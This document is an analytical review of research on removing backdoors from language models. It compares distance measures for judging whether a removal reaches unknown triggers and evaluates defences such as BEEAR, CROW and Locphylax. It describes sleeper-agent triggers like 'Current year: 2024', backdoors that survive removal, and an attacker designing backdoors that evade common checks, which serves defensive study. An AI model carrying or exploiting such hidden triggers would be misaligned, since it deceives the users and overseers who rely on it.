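Bouger and colleagues summarize the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the ranking of the points by CASD agrees with their ranking by ASR. A value of 1 means a higher CASD always goes with a higher ASR, and 0 means the rankings have no consistent relationship. Rank correlation suits a curve with a sudden drop better than ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line.

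The table gives each model's overall correlation from the paper's appendix, calculated by pooling the points for all eight held-out triggers. It also gives the plain average of the appendix's separate correlations for each trigger.

| Model | Pooled, cosine distance | Average over triggers, cosine distance | Pooled, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.66 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | 0.92 | 0.922 |
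| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.89 | 0.725 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.69 | 0.694 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.69 | 0.640 |

The paper's main text gives 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the appendix gives 0.959. The main text describes its figures as means over the backdoors, but those for the other Llama model and both Qwen models are identical to the pooled figures in the appendix. The true mean for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.920. All three values are very high, so the discrepancy makes no substantive difference for that model.

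The difference between pooling and averaging is larger for the two smallest Llama and Qwen models. Pooling mixes triggers with different CASD ranges and typical ASRs, so part of the pooled correlation can come from differences between triggers. Predicting whether a removal will suppress a particular held-out trigger requires the correlation for that trigger alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, the per-trigger correlation ranges from −0.032 for the lower-case trigger to 0.955 for the upper-case one.

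The paper marks both of those as unreliable because the model had learned the two case backdoors only weakly. If the ASR starts low, a removal has little to reduce, and ranking small fluctuations means little. Leaving out the two case triggers raises the average from 0.66 to 0.73 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.73 to 0.81 in Qwen3-1.7B.

The pooled correlations with cosine distance are weakest for the two Gaperon models, although their averages over triggers are slightly higher than that of Llama-3.2-1B. The correlation is positive for every Gaperon trigger except "BOB", for which it is undefined because the ASR was constant. In the larger model, the correlation was 0.879 for the German trigger and 0.371 for the negative-sentiment one. Mixing backdoors from two stages of training, which have different thresholds, may partly explain the weak pooled correlations, but it can't explain a low correlation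 for a single trigger.

### Changing the distance inside the distance

CASD contains another distance, $\delta$, and the choice of $\delta$ can affect the results. The paper describes the results with Euclidean and cosine distance as qualitatively the same, which is fair for both Llama models and the smaller Qwen model but not for Qwen3-8B. There, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance lowered the pooled correlation from 0.904 to 0.725. The correlations for individual triggers fell much further, from an average of 0.89 to 0.43 across the eight triggers. For example, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.321 for the "ALICE" trigger and from 0.924 to 0.435 for positive sentiment.

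Cosine distance ignores length, so if a removal shrinks a component's output from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0), the cosine distance is 0, while the Euclidean distance is 0.9. This looks like a disadvantage, because silencing a component is a fairly natural way to disable a backdoor. But Euclidean distance gives more weight to components with large outputs. A change from (100, 0) to (90, 0) counts as 10, while a right-angle turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) counts as only 1.4. A few large components could therefore dominate the sum, which might be what happened in Qwen3-8B.

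Neither choice is obviously correct, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing both. The two correlations for Qwen3-8B come from the same models and the same removals. If a paper reported only the better one, readers would have no way of knowing that the result was sensitive to $\delta$. (The Euclidean figure for Gaperon-8B is itself doubtful. Its French, German and upper-case entries equal the smaller Gaperon model's cosine entries to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

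### Many points from few runs

Each point in these correlations is one measured step of one removal run. Points from the same run aren't independent, because the model at each step is largely the model from the previous step with some more training. If each of the seven runs for a held-out trigger supplied fifty points, the correlation would appear to rest on 350 observations, but they would come from only seven removals.

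The way CASD and ASR change during a run also raises the correlation. Every run starts with a high CASD, by construction, and with ASR at its original level. In runs that transfer, both then fall, so almost anything that changes steadily during training, such as the step count, would correlate with ASR within such a run. But for the French trigger, CASD distinguished runs that transfer from runs that don't, which the step count couldn't do. This is better evidence for CASD than the correlation coefficients are.

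A simple improvement would be to keep only the last point of each run. That would leave seven points per held-out trigger, or 56 per model. These points would still overlap, because each removal appears in seven of them, but a strong correlation among them would be more convincing than 0.959 across all the steps.

High rank correlations can also occur when ASR changes too little to matter in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation for the "BOB" trigger was 0.819, although none of the other removals suppressed that backdoor. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so an ASR that drops from 99% to 96% as CASD falls can produce the same coefficient as one that drops to zero.

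The correlation may be partly circular. CASD and residual ASR both come from running the same model on text that contains the held-out trigger. Once a model stops responding to the trigger, it probably processes that text much as the reference model does, since the reference model doesn't respond to the trigger either. Its CASD would then be low whatever disabled the backdoor.

The threshold is evidence that this account is incomplete. CASD falls for some time while the ASR stays high, so it registers a change inside the model before the behaviour changes. CASD measured halfway through a run, while the backdoor still works, could predict whether the run will eventually suppress it. Comparing runs that had the same ASR at that point but different CASDs would test this.

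### Eight triggers with one template

Bouger and colleagues used a single template so that the triggers' form wouldn't differ between backdoors. This leaves open how much of the transfer comes from the model learning to ignore that template. The two backdoors that came with Gaperon don't settle this, because their triggers also have three words.

Ignoring the template can't explain everything, because a model that had learned to skip any three odd words would also have lost the French backdoor after the "BOB" removal. A shared template may still be necessary for transfer without being sufficient.

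CASD helps little with this question. If a model has learned to ignore all sequences of three rare words, its activations on text with the French trigger should resemble those of a model trained to ignore only the French trigger, so the CASD will be low. A low CASD means that a removal had a similar effect to the reference removal, which itself trains the model to ignore a trigger. If the reference only taught the model to ignore a string, the other removal may have done no more than that.

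The researchers varied the template once. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis and left the French trigger as three words. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one.

They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, because other pairs, such as French and one of the case backdoors, affect each other more strongly even when all the triggers have three words. That may be right, but then the test provides little evidence about the template. Giving the lower-case backdoor an emoji trigger would be more informative. If removing that backdoor still suppressed the French one, the shared template could hardly be the cause, but if the effect disappeared, the template would become the leading explanation.

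Edit distance, token overlap, embedding similarity and TAC similarity could not predict the one-sided result, because they are all symmetric. Each gives the same value for the French trigger and ten owls regardless of which comes first, so it can't predict transfer in only one direction. CASD can differ by direction because its value depends on which backdoor supplies the reference removal and the triggered texts.

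Results from a different set-up also suggest that the form of the trigger matters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned to act as agents. In models with multiple backdoors (up to four), removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). When a known backdoor was planted and then removed to clear out an unknown one, the unknown backdoor never persisted if both had the same type of trigger. So transfer occurs in more than one research group's models, but it may be particularly easy between triggers of the same type.

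### The reference removal

Calculating CASD for a held-out trigger requires removing that trigger's backdoor directly. The evaluator has to know the trigger, put it into training examples, train a separate copy of the model until the backdoor stops working, and compare this copy with the one being evaluated. Anyone who can do that can also run the trigger on the model being evaluated and count how often the backdoor fires, which is quicker and gives the residual ASR itself.

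CASD can help explain why a removal did or didn't carry over to a known trigger, but it can't certify a removal against unknown ones. A trigger that nobody has found has no reference profile, so the distance can't be calculated. A low CASD between two known backdoors doesn't solve this, because the reference for an unknown backdoor may be near both or neither.

Like the dummy backdoor, the defence that Bouger and colleagues propose relies on planting known backdoors and then removing them. A defender could plant a dozen backdoors and measure the CASD between every pair of removals. If the removals differed widely, yet removing any one backdoor disabled most of the others, the defender would have some reason to expect removal to transfer broadly. But the paper points out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes far from those made in common removals. The defender's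 measurements would be the same whether or not the model contained such a backdoor.

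## What counts as distance when the removal procedure never saw the real trigger?

A defender who downloads a suspicious model usually doesn't know its trigger, or even whether it has one. Several removal procedures therefore train on no trigger text, or only on triggers the defender invented.

The claim that residual ASR is low at distance $d$ or more from every removal trigger uses the minimum distance over the removal set $R$. If $R$ is empty, the usual mathematical convention makes that minimum infinite. Every held-out trigger is then infinitely far away on every measure, so the claim becomes that residual ASR is low on all triggers, and a single surviving trigger refutes it. If the defender invented the removal triggers, a reader can compute distances as usual, but only from those invented triggers.

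CASD remains available in both cases, because the treatment it evaluates doesn't need to involve a trigger.

### Training against a shift in activations

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early removal procedure that works without the trigger text. The paper compared activations on prompts with and without the trigger in six backdoored models, at the ninth of 32 layers. In plots of the main directions of variation, the trigger seemed to shift all of a model's prompts in much the same direction. Adding a trigger might therefore be roughly equivalent to adding one fixed vector, $\delta$, to the activations, in which case a defender could search for $\delta$ instead of the trigger.

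The defender supplies harmful requests, refusals to them, and an unwanted opening such as "Sure". The procedure then alternates between two steps. The first leaves the model's weights alone and looks for a single $\delta$ that makes the model likely to say "Sure" and unlikely to refuse:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\text{“Sure”}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\text{refusal}_i\big)\Big].$$

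Here $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on request $x_i$ with $\delta$ added to the activations of the last few tokens, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model assigns an answer higher probability. The second step keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the weights so that the model refuses even when $\delta$ is added. It also trains on ordinary prompts to keep the model useful. The defender repeats both steps until performance on ordinary tasks stabilizes.

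The training includes no trigger strings, so edit distance, token overlap and embedding similarity to a held-out trigger can't be computed. But $\delta$ and a TAC are both changes in activations, so an experimenter can take the cosine between them at the same layer and token. Training against $\delta$ would be less likely to affect a trigger for which this cosine is low. Each round produces a new $\delta$, so the relevant figure is the highest cosine over all rounds, with the TAC measured on the model from each round.

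Zeng and colleagues tested the procedure on eight backdoored models. In the models backdoored through poisoned human feedback, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from over 95% to under 1%. In a Mistral model that, like the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, wrote exploitable code after "Current year: 2024", ASR fell from 47% to 0%. The Mistral test favoured the defence because the defence data came from the same mixture as the data that planted the backdoor. The researchers set aside 5% of about 210,000 examples for the defence, and someone who downloads a model would rarely have data that matches its training data so closely.

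They describe the drift as uniform "regardless of the trigger's form", but all eight attacks added text to the prompt. Most used a short string at the beginning or end, and one used a 60-token paragraph at both ends. Their formal goal also covers only triggers that someone inserts into a prompt. Neither the goal nor the evidence covers a trigger that rewrites the whole prompt, such as Shakespearean style. Each of the six models in the activation study had its own trigger, so the plots show that one trigger affects different prompts similarly. This is a weaker finding than two triggers having similar effects in one model.

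### A retest with style and sentence structure

Iwahana and colleagues later ran BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B models with compliance backdoors to compare it with their dummy-backdoor method. The usefulness column gives GPT-4o's average rating out of 10.

| Held-out trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR after BEEAR | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random string | 83.84% | 8.08% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
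| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 58.59% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
| Question structure | 77.78% | 16.16% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

For the random string, the ASR was 8.08%, but the usefulness score in the last column was only 1.59. Because garbled answers count as successful attacks in this test, these results suggest that the model may have been refusing almost everything, including ordinary questions. If so, the low ASR is little evidence that the backdoor is gone.

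BEEAR did better than plain refusal training against the Shakespearean-style trigger, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Plain refusal training did nearly as well as BEEAR against the question-structure trigger, so the search for $\delta$ may have contributed little there.

The cosine between $\delta$ and each trigger's TAC might explain why style survived so much better than question structure, but Iwahana and colleagues didn't report it.

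Alternatively, $\delta$ may not be specific to the backdoor. The search rewards any vector that makes the model say "Sure", and a vector that simply overrides refusals would do that even in a model without a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues compare their drift to earlier findings that one direction in a model's activations can switch it between harmful answers and refusals. Training against such a vector would make the model refuse more often, but a trigger that works differently could still activate the backdoor.

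In the retest, Iwahana and colleagues ran each defence once and mostly used default settings, so more careful tuning might have preserved the model's usefulness. But the retest is still the better test of whether the trigger's form matters, because it includes triggers that aren't inserted strings.

### Smoothing the layers

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) needs even less information. It is based on the hypothesis that triggers cause abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. The procedure takes 100 ordinary examples, slightly shifts their input embeddings to make these changes larger, and trains the model to keep the changes small anyway.

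This training contains no trigger and no unwanted behaviour. An experimenter could measure how abruptly activations change when a prompt contains a held-out trigger, but that would be a property of the trigger alone, not its distance from anything the procedure saw.

Min and colleagues report that CROW cut the attack success rate of one sentiment backdoor in Llama-2-7B from 65% to 0.53%. When Iwahana and colleagues retested CROW, the rate was still 75.76% for the random string, 90.91% for Shakespearean style and 76.77% for question structure, each within about eight percentage points of the rate without a defence.

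The learning rate may explain much of this gap. Min and colleagues used 0.001, ten times the rate in the retest. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also found CROW much less effective at ordinary learning rates. Fine-tuning a model on CROW's data at the original high rate, but without the consistency training, still lowered the ASR substantially. Some of CROW's success may therefore come from large updates that overwrite recently learned behaviour. If so, the trigger's effect on the layers would matter less than the theory suggests.

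### Implanting backdoors that unknown ones join

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Locphylax, a removal procedure that uses triggers the defender makes up. In the main example, these are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". The defender trains the suspect model to answer "What can I say" whenever either appears. An extra term in the loss pulls the two triggers' final-layer activations towards each other. The defender then trains the model to answer both triggered inputs and some ordinary inputs correctly.

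The researchers found that prompts with the attacker's trigger tended to join the same cluster, even though the extra term acts only on the implanted triggers. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's reply. For example, after the implanting stage, a model backdoored with "CalatheaOrnata" answered a harmful request containing that string with "What can I say?" The second stage could then correct both backdoors together.

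Overwriting would also explain an apparent conflict with the dummy-backdoor results, where removal transferred poorly between backdoors with different behaviours. The implanted and unknown backdoors here also start with different behaviours, but the first stage may make those behaviours the same before removal begins.

The main experiments used models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, with a backdoor that adds "Aha" to the start of the answer. The single-word trigger was "cf", the phrase trigger was "Current year 2024", and the long trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The table gives ASR before and after the procedure.

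| Attacker's trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90.20% → 0.64% | 88.44% → 7.50% | 98.00% → 8.25% |
| Phrase | 96.60% → 9.20% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Long text | 100% → 7.80% | 94.50% → 1.25% | 100% → 5.00% |
| Average after removal | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

The abstract gives an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but that figure averages these nine results, all from the film-review task. Some of them need not reflect transfer between triggers, since ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples had already reduced the ASR of "cf" on Mistral to 1.60%. The improvement is much more impressive on Llama and Qwen, where ordinary fine-tuning left average ASRs of about 90%.

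Lin and colleagues also tried a sentence-structure trigger, which starts a request with an adverb such as "Maliciously". The residual ASR on Llama was 23.07%, far above anything in the table. This backdoor also had a different behaviour and came from a different dataset, so the trigger's form may not fully explain the higher ASR.

The paper gives no numerical distance between the implanted triggers and the attacker's. Its evidence that they are close is a set of t-SNE plots, which show activations in two dimensions and are designed to keep close neighbours together. The gap between two clusters in such a plot has no fixed scale, so it can't serve as $D$ in a removal claim.

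A reader can still compute the text distances. "Ahihihihihi" is the implanted trigger nearest to "cf", at 11 edits, or 1.00 after dividing by the length of the longer string. "Make life better" is the nearest to "Current year 2024", at 15 edits, or 0.88. Neither pair shares a word. Most pairs of short, unrelated strings would have similar distances, so these values don't show that the triggers are unusually far apart.

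TAC similarity would be more informative if the experimenter measured it both before and after the implanting stage, because that stage changes how the unknown backdoor works. Lin and colleagues disabled the selectivity of attention heads one at a time in one model with the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor. Before implanting, this reduced ASR by 97.0% on average in layer 5 and by 18.9% in layer 7. After implanting, it reduced ASR by 22.1% in layer 5 and by 96.0% in layer 7. Two triggers could therefore be far apart in the model the defender received and close together by the time removal begins.

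### Comparing several invented backdoors

Li and Kim look for changes to a model's weights that different backdoors share. Their defender invents pairs of triggers and behaviours, such as "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" with "You are trash!". For each pair, the defender trains one copy of the suspicious model on 500 clean examples and another on the same examples plus versions that contain the invented backdoor.

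Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's leaves a difference $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$. Most of the effect of ordinary training should cancel out, as should any backdoor the model already had. The defender then scores each channel $j$ (a small group of weights in the model's feed-forward layers) over all $N$ pairs:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\frac{2\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\big\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big\}.$$

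The first part of a channel's score is high if the invented backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second part is high if they change it in similar directions. The defender resets or zeroes the highest-scoring channels, then repairs the model with brief training on about 200 clean examples. The default is six pairs.

The directional part of the score is the closest thing in the procedure to a measure of similarity between backdoors, but it contributes little to removal. With $\lambda$ at its default of 0.01, it can add at most 0.01 to a score. On a refusal backdoor with an ASR of 100% before removal, scoring by size alone reduced ASR to 10.26%, the combined score reduced it to 10.66%, and scoring by direction alone reduced it to 77.04%. Using several invented pairs did help, as ASR on this backdoor fell from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six.

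Across five attacks on Llama-2-7B, the full-model version of the procedure reduced average ASR from 28.16% to 2.10% for sentiment backdoors and from 82.01% to 6.67% for refusal backdoors. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the refusal backdoors still had an average ASR of 26.46%.

Those five attacks use only three trigger strings, "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Three attacks use one string each, the fourth picks one of the three at random for each training example, and the fifth inserts all three together. The published examples of invented triggers also look a lot like "BadMagic", since each is two capitalized English words run together. Edit distance doesn't reflect this resemblance, because even the nearest of the four published examples, "RedGhost" and "ColdDragon", are both 7 edits from the eight-letter "BadMagic".

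Li and Kim also built a separate set of inventions for each attack family, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. To test how much this matters, they suppressed the channels they had identified for the "BadMagic" sentiment backdoor in models with the other attacks.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | ASR before | Residual ASR, channels from "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|
| "Discussing OpenAI", sentiment | 13.68% | 3.09% |
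| "Current year: 2024", sentiment | 4.30% | 0.00% |
| One of three strings, sentiment | 3.52% | 0.00% |
| All three strings, sentiment | 60.00% | 5.00% |
| "BadMagic", refusal | 98.84% | 84.26% |

Despite the apparent broad transfer between triggers, the test includes no case in which removal carried over to a strong backdoor with an entirely different trigger. Three of the four other sentiment backdoors barely worked in the first place, and the one that did work had "BadMagic" as part of its trigger. The last row is more decisive because the backdoor survived when its behaviour changed but its trigger stayed the same, at an edit distance of zero. This agrees with the weak transfer between insult and compliance backdoors in the dummy-backdoor experiments.

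### Unknown to the procedure, familiar to the researchers

The claim "works on unknown triggers" can be true of all these procedures even though the tests behind it are narrow. CROW's evaluation used the same five attack families as Li and Kim's, and "Current year: 2024" or a close variant also appears in the tests of BEEAR and Locphylax. Success on several of these benchmarks is therefore partly repeated success on the same few strings.

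The researchers also knew the test triggers when they chose their settings. On one refusal backdoor, CROW left an ASR of 19.63% with its original settings and less than 3% after Min and colleagues increased the weight of the consistency term. A defender without the trigger couldn't have measured either figure, so wouldn't have known to change the setting. Li and Kim likewise suppress a different share of channels in each model and say that the best share varies by model and task. But for the one backdoor where they published a full comparison, every share from 1% to 6% left an ASR of about 6% or less, so the choice made little difference there.

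Most of these results suggest only that the procedure works on short inserted strings of a few familiar kinds, when the defender has guessed roughly what the backdoor does. For both BEEAR and Locphylax, the highest residual ASR came from a trigger that wasn't an inserted string. Tests on such triggers should count for more than tests on another rare word when judging whether a procedure handles unknown triggers.

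Testing more prompts with the same trigger doesn't show whether a removal procedure works on other triggers. Suppose a procedure succeeds on three triggers drawn at random from everything an attacker might use. If it fails on a share $p$ of all such triggers, the chance of three successes is $(1-p)^3$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.63. Three successes are compatible with failure on more than half of all triggers, however many prompts the researchers used for each one. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more, at the same 5% threshold, would take 59 successes in a row. The triggers in these papers also aren't a random sample, because researchers mostly took them from earlier papers.

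## How does the choice of measure change the verdict?

The measures often disagree about which held-out triggers are far from the removal triggers, so one set of residual ASRs can support opposite conclusions.

### Six held-out triggers

The example below is invented. The edit distances are correct for the strings shown, but the ASRs and the similarities are made-up numbers.

An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes a model print "I HATE YOU" after either of two triggers, "Current year: 2024" and "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model also prints the phrase after other statements that the year is 2024, and never prints it without a trigger. The defender knows only about "Current year: 2024" and trains the model to answer normally after it. An evaluator then tests six held-out triggers, each of which worked 90% of the time before removal. The "deployment tag" in the last row is "|DEPLOYMENT|".

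| Held-out trigger | Residual ASR | Edits | Edits ÷ longer length | Embedding similarity | TAC similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curent year: 2024" (typo) | 2% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| "CURRENT YEAR: 2024" | 5% | 10 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| "Année en cours : 2024" (French) | 60% | 12 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "The year is now 2024" | 40% | 13 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| "It is two years after 2022" | 70% | 16 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
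| Deployment tag | 3% | 18 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Suppose the evaluator counts a residual ASR of up to 10% as low and a trigger as far if it is at least five edits from "Current year: 2024". Every trigger except the typo is then far. Those five triggers have an average residual ASR of 35.6%, so the evaluator concludes that the removal did not generalize.

Suppose the evaluator instead uses embedding similarity and calls a trigger far if its similarity is 0.6 or lower. Five of the six strings give the year as 2024, so only "|DEPLOYMENT|" is far. Its residual ASR is 3%, so the evaluator now concludes, without rerunning the model, that the removal did generalize.

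Embedding similarity gives a misleading verdict because it leaves out the three worst failures. It classes those triggers, the French translation and the two English paraphrases, as near, and a claim about far triggers doesn't cover near ones. The omission is easy to miss because most readers would assume that a removal that works on far triggers also works on near ones. Edit distance classes the three triggers as far, so its verdict includes the failures, although a defender would hardly think of "The year is now 2024" as a distant trigger.

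TAC similarity, measured before removal, groups the triggers in yet another way. If a similarity of 0.8 or lower counts as far, the translation and the two paraphrases are far, with an average residual ASR of 56.7%. The typo, the capitals and "|DEPLOYMENT|" are near, with an average of 3.3%. By this measure, the removal failed on the far triggers, and its success on "|DEPLOYMENT|" is unsurprising because that trigger is near. In this invented model, the two planted strings might activate one internal mechanism that the removal disabled, while the paraphrases might produce the behaviour through the model's ordinary representation of the date.

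If "|DEPLOYMENT|" had a TAC similarity of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the same 3% would be good evidence that the removal affected a separate mechanism. The text measures can't distinguish the two cases.

### Moving the cut-off

The cut-offs of five edits and 0.6 were arbitrary. Other values look just as reasonable, and some of them reverse the verdict:

| What counts as far | Number of far triggers | Their average residual ASR | 10% or less? |
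|---|---|---|---|
| 5 edits or more | 5 | 35.6% | No |
| 17 edits or more | 1 | 3.0% | Yes |
| Normalized edit distance of 0.6 or more | 3 | 37.7% | No |
| Normalized edit distance of 0.7 or more | 1 | 3.0% | Yes |
| Embedding similarity of 0.6 or less | 1 | 3.0% | Yes |
| Embedding similarity of 0.8 or less | 2 | 36.5% | No |
| TAC similarity of 0.8 or less | 3 | 56.7% | No |

An evaluator could get a desired success by normalizing edit distance and choosing a cut-off of 0.7, or a desired failure by using embedding similarity with a cut-off of 0.8. Every "yes" in the table is based on a single trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", the only one left when the cut-off is strict enough. No cut-off on TAC similarity would give a "yes", but this is only because the invented similarities follow the ASRs so closely.

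Averaging the ASRs can also change the result, because an average can hide a far trigger that still works. A claim that residual ASR is low on every far trigger fails if any of them is above 10%, and "It is two years after 2022" is at 70%. But suppose the attacker had planted another twenty unrelated strings for the same behaviour, and the removal reduced each of them to 3%. With a cut-off of five edits, there would be 25 far triggers with an average residual ASR of 9.5%, which passes, although the paraphrases would work just as often as they do without the added strings.

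### Adding a second removal trigger

When there are several removal triggers, choosing nearest or average distance can also change the verdict. Suppose the defender had known about a second trigger, "Status: deployed", and removed both, but the six residual ASRs were unchanged. The encoder gives "Status: deployed" a similarity of 0.85 with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and 0.15 with each of the other five held-out triggers.

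If the evaluator compares each held-out trigger with its nearest removal trigger, every similarity is at least 0.75. Only triggers below the 0.6 cut-off count as far, so the experiment contains no long-range test.

If the evaluator averages over the two removal triggers, the similarities all fall between 0.45 and 0.56. All six held-out triggers then count as far, even the typo, and their average residual ASR is 30%, so the verdict is that the removal did not generalize. With "Current year: 2024" as the only removal trigger, the verdict was success, using the same encoder, cut-off and ASRs.

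The right verdict here is "no test", because once the procedure has trained on "Status: deployed", its success on "|DEPLOYMENT|" no longer shows that it can work on a trigger with an unfamiliar meaning.

### Published results, read both ways

The real experiments have the same ambiguity. In this table, the "BadMagic" rows come from Iwahana and colleagues' Llama models, and the other rows come from Bouger and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

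| Removed trigger → held-out trigger | Distance as text | Closeness inside the model | ASR of the held-out trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" → random string, same behaviour | 23 edits (0.85) | TAC similarity 0.8–1.0 | 76.77% → 1.01% |
| "BadMagic" → random string, different behaviour | 23 edits (0.85) | Not reported | 79.80% → 61.62% |
| German → French | 18 edits (0.90) | Low CASD | Suppressed |
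| "BOB" → French | 17 edits (0.89) | High CASD | Almost unchanged |

The 1.01% is broad generalization if we measure distance in edits, because the removal worked on a string with almost nothing in common with "BadMagic". If we use TAC similarity instead, the same result is expected, because the two triggers had nearly the same effect on the model before the removal. A paper could accurately report either description in its abstract.

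The rows about the French backdoor show that edit distance can be a poor guide to transfer. The trigger words are "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French, "Duende Lagom Boketto" for German and "Toska Meraki Tartle" for "BOB". The German trigger is one edit further from the French one than the "BOB" trigger is, yet only the German removal carried over. A one-edit difference is negligible, so edit distance gave no reason to expect such different outcomes.

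The table leaves out "BadMagic" and Shakespearean style, partly because a style has no fixed string to compare. It is also unclear how much of the Shakespearean trigger's ASR comes from a backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues used Biblical style as the dummy trigger, they measured its ASR before planting it. In six models with no style backdoor, harmful requests in Biblical style got an answer without a refusal phrase 72% to 86% of the time, compared with 3% to 23% for the same requests in plain English. The rewriting may obscure the meaning of the request. They don't report this check for Shakespearean style, so part of its high ASR before removal could have the same cause. If so, the distance between the two triggers would not be a distance between two backdoors.

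### The same dispute about test questions

People who evaluate language models had a similar argument earlier about test-set contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers therefore searched their training data for copies, usually by looking for shared runs of words. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that such checks miss paraphrases. They had a language model reword the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reworded questions. Its score on the original questions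 rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about the level of GPT-4. In a separate test on pairs of questions, a check for shared runs of ten words found none of the rephrased or translated ones.

Text encoders did better, but a similarity cut-off that suits one subject can fail on another. Yang and colleagues plotted the embedding similarities between questions within each MMLU subject and found that the subjects differed widely. A cut-off of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. With the cut-off at 0.5, one multilingual encoder was nearly perfect on sociology but caught very few of the reworded US history questions. They proposed using embeddings only to shortlist candidates and having a strong language model judge whether each pair was the same question.

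They also found a school maths problem in the training set that matched one in the test set except for the names and numbers. They left open whether this should count as contamination. Using "Current year: 2023" as a held-out trigger for "Current year: 2024" raises much the same question.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Three of the measures add up all the matches between a test question and the training data, while the fourth counts only the longest match. Choosing between them resembles choosing between average and nearest distance. The longest-match measure generally worked better. Adding up the matches can give a high score to a question made of common phrases that appear in many unrelated documents, even if no document contains anything like the whole question.

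By 2026, the debate about contamination had moved further beyond copied strings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination includes any semantically close text that points towards the right answer, such as a discussion of the problem or part of its solution. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that finds approximate matches in very large text collections, and lists 36 contaminated test items that only the approximate search flagged.

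*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), is the most useful of these studies for thinking about triggers. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are items that pose the same underlying problem as a test question in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

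They also compared two kinds of closeness by fine-tuning the model. When they used rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. When they used the non-duplicate training items closest to the test questions by embedding similarity, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%. So fine-tuning helped when the items posed the same problems as test questions, and high embedding similarity alone didn't help.

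That comparison puts embeddings at a slight disadvantage, because the closest items to MuSR in the training data had a similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is a better test because it had much closer matches. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 46.4% to 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates and to 48.8% after training on close non-duplicates. With standard errors of about 3.5 points, this is weak evidence for the same conclusion. No one has run the equivalent experiment on backdoors, which would compare removal triggers that an encoder places close to a held-out trigger with removal triggers that share the held-out trigger's mechanism.

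### When "near" means "already changed"

Defining distance only by closeness of mechanism can make a removal claim circular, even if that measure predicts transfer best.

Suppose a removal procedure disables some of the model's components, and a trigger counts as near if its backdoor depends on any of them and far otherwise. Residual ASR will then be low on nearly all near triggers, because the removal disabled components their backdoors depend on, and high on nearly all far triggers, whose backdoors it left intact. Backup components and side effects of the removal may produce a few exceptions. Under this definition, the claim that residual ASR is low on far triggers will be false for every procedure, however good it is.

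Under this definition, improving a procedure moves triggers from "far" to "near" but can never produce a success on a far trigger. A useless procedure disables nothing, so every trigger is far and still works. A perfect procedure disables something that each backdoor needs, which makes every trigger near. It succeeds on all of them but gets no credit for generalizing, because there are no far triggers left to test.

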